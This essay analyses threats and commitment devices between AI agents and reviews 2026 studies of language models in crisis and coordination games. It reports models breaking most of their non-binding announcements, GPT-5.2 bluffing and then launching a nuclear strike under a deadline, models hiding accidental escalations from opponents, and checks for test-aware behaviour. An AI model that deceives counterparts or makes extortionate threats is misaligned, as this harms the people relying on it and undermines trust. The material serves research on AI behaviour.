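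People can also recognise that other kinds of ignorance are useful. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let participants turn down free information about which of two games they were playing, and told their partners what they had chosen. Participants recognised that staying ignorant could make the other player more cooperative. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents might choose not to store new data for strategic reasons, though they would find this hard to prove, as would agents that claim to have forgotten something.

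Not looking, like refusing, doesn't protect Bob if Alice has already wired the button. She may also be able to make him notice. Baumann points out that it matters whether an agent can send a message the other doesn't want to receive, and that a threatener might carry out part of a threat to prove its commitment. If Alice did this, Bob would find it hard to ignore losing his first $100.

### The gap between locking and checking

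The order of events depends on how quickly each side can check what the other has done. Suppose Alice plans to commit to a threat and Bob plans to commit to refusing it, each at a random moment in the same 24 hours. Each will hold back if they have already learned of the other's commitment, but that news arrives only after a delay. Nothing else discourages either of them from committing.

| Delay before the other side can check | Chance that both bind themselves | Alice's average result | Bob's average loss |
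|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | gains $500 | $500 |
| 1 hour | 8% | gains $418 | $1,275 |
| 6 hours | 44% | gains $63 | $4,656 |
| 12 hours | 75% | loses $250 | $7,625 |

In this illustration, a delay of more than about seven hours makes Alice's plan unprofitable, so she would drop it if she understood the odds. If she misjudged them, Bob would bear most of the loss. The same delay can also keep Bob's refusal to look from deterring her. If he closes his eyes at nine and she learns of it at once, she leaves the button alone, but if she learns of it only at eleven, after wiring the button at ten, she is already bound.

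A gap after the check hurts the threatener instead, because Alice's threat would be less credible if she could undo her commitment after Bob had inspected it.

Who gains from readability in a particular case depends on who can read whom, how much effort reading takes compared with its value to the reader, and whether each side learns of the other's commitment, or of its refusal to look, before binding itself. If only one agent can read the other, and can do so easily and in time, the readable agent should usually win a contest over threats. If both can read each other, either could win in theory. An experiment could give both agents full access to each other's code and vary only which one may bind itself first. If changing the order changed the winner, the order of commitment would matter more than skill at prediction.

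## How current AI agents handle threats and commitments

Four studies from 2026 show how language models behave when they can threaten one another, announce their plans or sign agreements. None gave a model a commitment device that it couldn't undo or varied k, the cost of commitment, so they can't show whether cheaper commitment leads to more threats. They do show how models treat non-binding threats and promises, which a commitment device must outperform to be worth its cost.

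### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The signal included a conditional statement, such as what the model would do if the other side advanced. The action could be any of 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Both sides moved at once, and on later turns each could compare what the other had signalled with what it had done.

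Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). The rate was similar for threats made by Claude (29%) and GPT-5.2 (27%). But GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the overall figure mostly reflects how opponents responded to that model, which often did less than it had threatened.

Nuclear moves were no better than words at getting opponents to de-escalate. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 moves that involved nuclear weapons, including mere alerts. For actual nuclear use, Payne gives a rate of 18% in the main results and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

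Even 27% overstates what the threats achieved, because "de-escalation" only meant choosing a less aggressive action than before. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

These results don't show that the models are good at resisting threats. The 27% isn't compared with turns when nobody had made a threat, so we can't tell whether threats made retreat more or less likely. The game also penalized backing down, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a lead of five points won. Bob pays Alice $1,000 expecting her to leave him alone, but a model that gave way in Payne's game lost ground and faced the same opponent on the next turn,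 so refusing was often sensible. The scenarios also encouraged refusal, for instance by warning a leader that allies would defect at any sign of weakness.

Some threats could also gain territory even if the opponent ignored them. Threatening to destroy the enemy's cities could do so because it counted as an action on the ladder, though its effect was smaller until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Alice's threat, by contrast, gains her nothing unless Bob gives in.

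Still, the 27% gives a rough idea of how often a binding threat would have to work to be worth making. If 27% of targets paid when Alice bluffed, each bluff would earn her $270 on average. Binding herself would then earn more only if over 51% of targets gave in to the bound threat when commitment was free, or over 78% when it cost $400. Payne's simulation doesn't show whether a binding threat would have been that much more persuasive.

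### Credibility and deadlines

Payne also argues that when each side finds the other credible, conflict can speed up instead of stopping. The evidence is one game per model, in which the model played itself.

| Model | How credible each side found the other | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
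| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These three games don't support the argument. The pair with low credibility took a nuclear step first. The two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other credible too, but never went beyond nuclear signalling in all 40 turns. Claude and GPT-5.2 also played different scenarios, so the difference between their games may have little to do with the models.

There is better support for a related observation, that the effect of credibility depends on what others believe the agent will do. Being easy to predict helps Bob only if Alice predicts that he will refuse. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents believed it and pressed ahead, and it lost all four of these games against other models.

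GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40 turns. The wins in the table exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action score without | Average action score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
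| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one. In one game with a deadline, two states were competing for mining rights that would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike, so it launched one and won. This fits the idea that concern about future dealings restrains an agent only while it expects to have them. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular stories, including a planned coup and an expected first strike, so the stories may explain part of the difference.

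One of these games shows how a commitment device might have prevented harm. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took, and near the end Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were another bluff. GPT-5.2 then chose a large tactical nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the simulation escalated to all-out war. If Gemini could have verified that this threat was real, it might have given way. But no model made a concession at any point in the tournament, so proof might not have been enough.

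Accidents of this kind occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Each model had information about which of its own escalations were accidental, and its instructions suggested that it consider telling the other side. No model did so, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Similarly, if an automatic trigger misfires and harms a target that has already paid, the target may not believe it was a mistake.

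The simulation did not let players delegate a threat to an automated system. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over whether it is carried out. This follows Schelling's argument that giving up the last chance to turn back makes a threat more credible. A language model facing such a threat might not react as these human respondents did.

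### Announcements that bind nobody

Carrying out a threat means keeping one's word when doing so is no longer in one's interest. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models keep their word in games where each player announces an action and then chooses privately. The researchers gave nine models six games with groups of three to five players. They told each model what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, instructed it to maximise its payout, and asked what it would do. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty.

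In one game, a player who volunteers gets nothing. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if someone else does and loses $5 if nobody does. A model that has announced it will volunteer can therefore gain $1 by breaking its word, as long as another player volunteers.

The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Most were close to that average, but one small model, Qwen3-30B, broke only 29% of its announcements. When a model could gain by breaking its announcement without harming the group, it did so 73% of the time. When it could gain only at the group's expense, it did so 38% of the time. GPT-5.1 rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, most of the reasoning showed little sign that the model had noticed it was breaking its announcement.

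This supports the argument's starting point, that a bare threat is empty. In Alice's place, most of these models would probably back down after a refusal. The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the models had been told to maximise their payout and hadn't chosen the announcements themselves. The experiments also didn't measure how hard it would be to train a model that always follows through, which is part of k.

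A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five that played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, wrote its own public announcement after hearing those of earlier speakers, and then chose its action. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The study covered 126 combinations of models, games and speaking order, with 20 trials of each.

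How often a model did what it announced depended heavily on the game. In groups of identical models, Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% in another. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97%, and Llama between 10% and 99%. An agent's honesty in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would carry out a threat in another, which limits how well a good record can substitute for a commitment device.

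Reading the private plans would often have been more informative. In the conditions where models broke their word most, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a plan the model had already written down. A rival who could read those plans would have known not to believe the announcements. But it would have missed most of GPT-5.2's broken promises in the volunteering game, because only 4.5% of those were planned. A written plan may also not reflect how the model really decides, and a model that knew rivals could read its plans might write them differently.

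### When models disagree about what an announcement means

Shi and colleagues saw the clearest effect when they mixed the models in a game called the Diner's Dilemma. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders either a cheap or an expensive dish. Each gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But whatever the rest order, a diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, because the other four pay for most of it.

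A single Llama agent did badly in a group with four agents of another type:

| The other four agents | Llama's average when it announces first | The others' average in that case | Llama's average when it announces last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 |

Llama behaved as though announcements were binding, and tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish anyway. A player who orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one earns −1.8. Llama's average earnings when it announced first therefore imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though Llama could see after every round which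 players had broken their word.

Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. This resembles the result of Kovařík and colleagues in which an agent loses by learning what its rival will do. However, that agent learned something true and was right to adapt to it, whereas Llama adapted to false announcements and could have avoided the loss by ignoring them.

A model that takes announcements at face value might also pay anyone who threatened it. A threatener wouldn't need a commitment device against such a model, because a bluff would work just as well. This is a guess, since the study didn't include threats. The gap was also much smaller in other games, at most 0.45 in one where players contributed to a shared pool and less than 0.4 in three others.

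Claude and GPT-5.2 fared equally well when they played each other. In the first round, both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although they still ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2 each. Repeated dealings made their announcements reliable but didn't make them more cooperative. They learned to announce honestly what they were going to do anyway, like Schelling's firm that warns it will match a rival's price cut. Threats are harder to make reliable this way, because the threatener would rather not carry them out.

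### Contracts written into the prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing commitment devices. It contains 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks, each structured as a standard two-player game, such as Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the main results, the same model chose for both sides. Across 15 models, the choices produced the best total outcome 61% of the time. In the 379 Chicken scenarios, the rate ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 36% for Qwen3 8B.

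The researchers then tried to improve the outcomes of six models by adding a description of an institution to each scenario. The institution was an exchange of messages, a binding contract, a contract with penalties for breaking it, side payments, or a trusted mediator who gives each side private advice. All five helped on average. The mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, but the contract raised it by only 3.

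In Chicken, the contract made crashes more common. Both drivers went straight and crashed 6% of the time without any added text, 26% with messages, and 38% with contracts. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. That is the right response if the other driver is bound to swerve and you aren't, but it leads to a crash when both drivers reason this way.

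The contract was only a description, and each model remained free to choose whether to swerve. The result illustrates a danger for agents whose commitments are hard to verify, because each may count on the other being bound when neither is. It isn't evidence that binding devices cause crashes, since a contract that bound both drivers to swerve would have made a crash impossible.

The contract with penalties resembles the forfeit that would bind Alice to press her button. However, the four versions of each text differed only in style (conversational, formal, focused on credibility, or heavily moral), and the models didn't choose whether to sign a contract. The experiment therefore can't show how changing a contract's price would affect its use.

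Cobben and colleagues also found that a game's presentation changes how models play it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, both sides cooperated 47% of the time. When the researchers gave only the payoffs, without a story, models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time. An experiment on threats could therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether it described a hospital facing a ransom demand or showed a grid of numbers.

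The models might also have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. The researchers had another model search the written reasoning for signs that a model knew it was being tested and changed its behaviour as a result. It found such signs in 0.34% of cases on average. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could only catch awareness that a model put into words.

### A direct test of the thesis

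A proper test of the thesis would give agents a working commitment device and vary its price. It could use the numbers from Alice and Bob's case. One model plays Alice and another plays Bob, and each starts with $10,000 in experimental money. Alice can leave Bob alone, make a bare threat to press the button unless he pays $1,000, or pay k to bind herself to the same threat. If she binds herself and Bob refuses, the researchers' software presses the button, and neither model can stop it. This destroys Bob's money and charges Alice $500. Bob learns from the software whether Alice is bound, so he doesn't have to rely on her claim.

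The researchers would set k at random to $0, $100, $400, $700 or $1,000 and keep everything else the same. They would record how often Alice made each kind of threat, how often Bob paid, and how often the button fired. The possible results would have different implications:

| As k falls | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Bound threats and executed threats both become more common | The thesis is right, and cheap commitment increases harm |
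| Bound threats become more common but executed threats don't | Cheap commitment moves money from targets to threateners without more destruction |
| Bound threats replace bare ones, and the total stays the same | Devices mostly take the place of bluffs |
| Nothing changes | Something other than k limits threats |

The last result would be the hardest to interpret. Developers train models to avoid harming people, and a model that won't extort anybody will leave Bob alone whatever the value of k. The researchers could check for this by also changing the size of the demand. If Alice made no more threats when she stood to gain $5,000 than when she stood to gain $100, she wouldn't be weighing gains against costs, and her indifference to k would be little evidence for or against the thesis. The researchers could also include milder settings, such as a price war, and train some agents purely on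 their earnings in the game. Those agents would show which behavior the incentives reward, which the researchers could compare with the behavior that current training produces in ordinary models.

Alice should also state, before each choice, how likely she thinks Bob is to pay. The researchers could then see whether she threatens when her own estimate makes a threat worthwhile. If she doesn't threaten at k = 0 because she expects Bob to refuse, targets have deterred her. If she expects Bob to pay and still doesn't threaten, a more likely explanation is her training or a failure to work out her best option.

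A comparison group in which Alice can't threaten would show how often Bob sends money for other reasons, such as a wish to be helpful. Different models should also be paired with each other, because a test with five Llama agents would not have shown how badly a Llama agent does among agents that ignore their own announcements.

Further versions could test the replies to the thesis. Bob could buy a device, also at varying prices, that binds him to refuse. Depending on the game, he would choose before Alice, after her, or at the same time. If commitment races are a real danger, both agents should often bind themselves when neither can see the other's choice, and the button should fire whenever both do. If Bob's device protects him, Alice should threaten less when he can buy it first. The software could also report Alice's commitment correctly only 90% or 60% of the time. Comparing these conditions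 would separate the value of being bound from the value of proving it.

Such an experiment needs many games, mainly because executed threats may be rare. About 100 games at each price would usually be enough to distinguish a 40% threat rate from a 60% one, but distinguishing a 2% execution rate from a 5% one would take about 590 games per price, or roughly 3,000 for all five prices. That is far more than Payne's 21 games, but Shi and colleagues ran more than 25,000 rounds of repeated games. The games would also need to cover many different stories. When Cobben and colleagues repeated the same scenarios, models made their usual choice 92% of the time, so running one story 590 times would mostly produce the same answer. Researchers would also have to repeat the test as new models appear, since developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies.
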